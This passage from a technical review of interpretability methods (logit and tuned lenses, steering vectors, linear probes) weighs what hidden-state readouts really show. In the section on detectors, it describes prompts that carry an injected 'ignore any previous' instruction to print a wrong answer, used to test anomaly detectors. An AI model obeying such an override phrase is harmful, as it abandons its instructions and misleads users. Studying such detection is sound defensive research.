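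where $r(h,v)$ is the state $h$ with its component along $v$ set to the average. With the tuned lens as $f$, this measures a direction's influence on the lens, and with the rest of the model as $f$, its influence on the output. The two rankings largely agreed in Pythia 410M. But removing even the directions that mattered least to the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model depends slightly on directions that the lens almost ignores.

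A direction could strongly influence both the lens's prediction and the model's output but push them towards different words. To test this, the researchers replaced the state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. They recorded how each token's log-probability changed in the lens and in the model's output. They then measured agreement with what amounts to a correlation between the two lists of changes, giving more weight to probable tokens. In Pythia 160M, agreement was higher in later layers, as expected with less computation remaining, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This supports the lens's readings on average, but the lens can still be wrong about a single word.

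### A small component with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a concept's representation their Jacobian lens captures. They took the hidden state just before Sonnet 4.5 answered a request to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the result by a sum of 16 lens directions with non-negative weights. This lens component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

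To test the lens component of the concept vectors separately from the remainder, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped the item for another along one part of the vectors at a time. Swapping along the lens component put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping along the pure lens directions did so in 88%.

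Naming a word is a favourable test for this lens, which selects directions by their effect on the words a model outputs. The lens component holds 6 to 7% of the variance, so it is normally just over a quarter as long as the remainder. The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the result shows the component's effect per unit of length, not its contribution at its normal size.

Two-step questions are a harder test because the swapped concept is not the answer. Swapping the lens component changed the answer to the one matching the new concept in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The researchers suspected that later layers were recomputing the new concept from the remainder and writing it back into the lens directions. When they held the relevant lens components at their original values throughout the network, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.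 Most of its effect therefore seems to pass through the lens directions. But this control also keeps the original concept in place at every layer, which may favour the original answer.

The remainder can also affect a model without the model reporting it. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, a LessWrong post about Llama 3.3 70B, describes adding either part of a concept vector to the hidden states and asking the model whether it noticed a hidden thought. The model named the concept in 80% of trials with the lens part and in none with the remainder. Yet the remainder raised the log-probability of the concept's word in every trial, by up to 21.1 nats, which makes the word more than a billion times as probable. Presumably the word was so improbable to begin with that the model still didn't say it.

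Answering multiple-choice questions seems to depend little on words that appear in the lens but not in the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but the MMLU score barely changed. However, they kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, which probably included the answer letters, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses an early lead for A.

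### Directions that steer a model but decode to nonsense

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, started from directions that change a model's behaviour and checked whether a lens could read the corresponding answers. A function vector is the average difference that worked examples make to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt. Nadaf computed it from 15 prompts with examples and 15 without, then added it to the state for a new prompt:

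$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\big(\bar h_\ell^{\,\text{with examples}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{without}}\big).$$

The twelve tasks included naming capital cities, forming plurals and giving a word's first letter. Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as a success if the model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time at the best layer and steering strength. The logit lens counted as a success if the right answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at its best layer, without steering.

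| | Lens succeeds | Lens fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering succeeds** | 58 | 10 |
| **Steering fails** | 3 | 1 |

Steering worked in ten cases where the lens did not recover the answer. For capital cities in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens reached at most 5.6%.

But the two accuracies measure different things. The lens is scored on the next token alone, while the steered model is scored on whether the answer appears anywhere in its next few tokens. The lens's 5.6% came at layer 32, Llama's last, where the logit lens should reproduce the model's own output. The unsteered model therefore seldom had the capital among its most likely next tokens, and an accurate readout would seldom show it. Even with steering, the lens showed the capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. This suggests that the answer usually came later in the text or began with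 a different token from the one Nadaf looked for. In the first-letter task, which accounts for three of the ten cases, a single letter can also easily appear in three tokens of text by chance.

Representational drift is another possible explanation. Nadaf tested it with a simplified tuned lens that multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own factor and adds a constant. This raised only one of 14 cases above the 10% threshold. (The four extra cases probably come from a sentiment task that the main comparison scored differently.) Nadaf concludes that drift is not the cause, but the test rules out only changes in the scale and offset of single entries. A diagonal map cannot move information between entries, so in the three-word example it could not undo a layer that swaps the two entries. The lens also learned to match the final hidden state, not the final prediction, so it could improve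 that match without making the answer more readable.

A small nonlinear network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, it placed the correct first letter in its top ten for 91% of new words, compared with 8% for the logit lens. A control network trained on shuffled labels reached 35%, so most of this success depended on the hidden state. Nadaf describes such answers as nonlinearly encoded but did not test an ordinary linear map, which might have found them too.

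The other five cases are weak evidence that the answer was absent. Three of them involve the colours of objects, where the shuffled control already scored between 88% and 99% because there are so few common colours. That left little room for a decoder to beat the control by the five points the study required.

Nadaf's results on the function vectors themselves are stronger evidence. The vectors for past tense, plurals and Spanish translation could steer models with over 90% accuracy, but decoding them directly gave fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Nadaf suggests that a function vector encodes an operation, such as forming a plural, which later layers carry out on the word in the prompt. If so, the vector need not contain any particular answer. Steering often worked best at early layers, where the logit lens is unreliable, so a better lens might decode these vectors more successfully.

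### Similar states and leftover information

Comparing hidden states without decoding them can also give a false impression of what the model uses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tracks words such as "bank" through GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B, in pairs of sentences that give the word different meanings. The cosine distance between the two hidden states was largest in the middle layers and then shrank. In Qwen, its median rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63, then fell to 0.42. But the next-token predictions for the two sentences kept moving apart until the last layers.

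When Scott and colleagues copied a late hidden state from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. The model had therefore kept the distinction even as the states became more similar. A large effect is expected this late because few layers remain to change the result, but the comparison still shows that states a small distance apart can produce very different outputs.

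Some of the sentence pairs are unsuitable. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are the same up to "pen", so a decoder-only model's hidden states at "pen" must be identical. The pair still passed a check that the next-token predictions differ, so the researchers must have made that check at another position.

Information can also survive to the output without any bearing on the answer. *What do your logits know?* asked three models that accept images whether a certain object was in a picture, and required a one-word reply. The researchers then used linear probes to recover the object's colour, one of eight, from different parts of the computation. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B, where guessing gives 12%:

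| What the probe could read | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% |
| Tuned lens logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% |
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% |
| The same number of logits as in the second row, all from the final layer | 85% |

The probes could also recover properties the question had not mentioned, such as the object's size when the question gave only its colour and shape. The second row matters most for layer-wise preferences because it shows that the yes-or-no trajectory varies with the object's colour. Two trajectories may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how strongly the model favours an answer.

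### Comparing a readout with simpler detectors

A trajectory might still help detect unusual behaviour, even if nobody can say what it represents. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability of each answer at every layer and fitted outlier detectors to the trajectories from normal prompts. With the tuned lens, the detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on five of the nine sets.

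A simpler detector measured how far the middle layer's hidden state was from its usual range. It did as well as the tuned lens on six datasets and better on two. The tuned lens did better only on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, where it ranked an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the simpler detector.

Neither detector was compared with one that reads only the text. Every attacked prompt contained the same sentence apart from the wrong answer, so a search for "Ignore any previous" would have found them all. A fairer comparison would use an outlier detector fitted to the word counts of normal prompts, since fitting it would not require knowing the attack in advance. Gilg and colleagues made a similar comparison for task preferences, and their probe outperformed a separate text encoder. Without such a baseline, a detector's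 accuracy may reflect information available from the prompt's text alone.

### Checking the claim that a model preferred A at layer 15

Suppose a 32-layer model answers a two-option question with A, and the logit lens at layer 15 gives A a logit 1.5 higher than B's. This lead could have several causes other than a preference that the model uses to choose its answer.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that supports the claim |
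|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 predicts neither letter | Add up the probabilities of A and B in the full vocabulary | The total is high enough for the layer to give an answer |
| The readout favours A on every question | Use closely matched questions whose answer is B | The lead changes to B |
| The model favours the letter A or the first position | Move the labels and the answer texts separately | The lead follows the answer text |
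| The logit lens misreads the format of layer 15 | Decode with a full-matrix tuned lens, without its constant | The tuned lens also favours A |
| The tuned lens predicts A from a clue in the prompt | Mention A without endorsing it | The mention alone produces no lead |
| The wording of the question gives away the model's choice | Predict the choice from the text alone | The readout predicts new choices better |

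To test whether the model uses the lead, the researcher can reverse the hidden state's component along the direction that separates A from B. This turns A's lead of 1.5 at layer 15 into a lead of 1.5 for B, a change of 3.

The change is almost certain to have some effect on the output, because the residual stream carries it forward unless a later layer cancels it. If the final hidden state is three times as long as the one at layer 15, normalisation shrinks the change from 3 to 1. With all later updates held fixed, A's final lead would therefore fall from 6 to 5.

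The researcher then repeats the reversal and lets the later layers respond. If the output changes to B, with a lead of 2, the total effect is 8 and the later layers have amplified the change. Reversing a random direction by the same amount should have much less effect; otherwise, the result may only reflect general damage to the model. If A's lead instead falls to 5.8, the later layers have compensated for most of the change. If it falls to 5, they have passed the change along unchanged, and the evidence supports only the claim that the preference for A was readable at layer 15 and contributed 0.5 to A's final lead.
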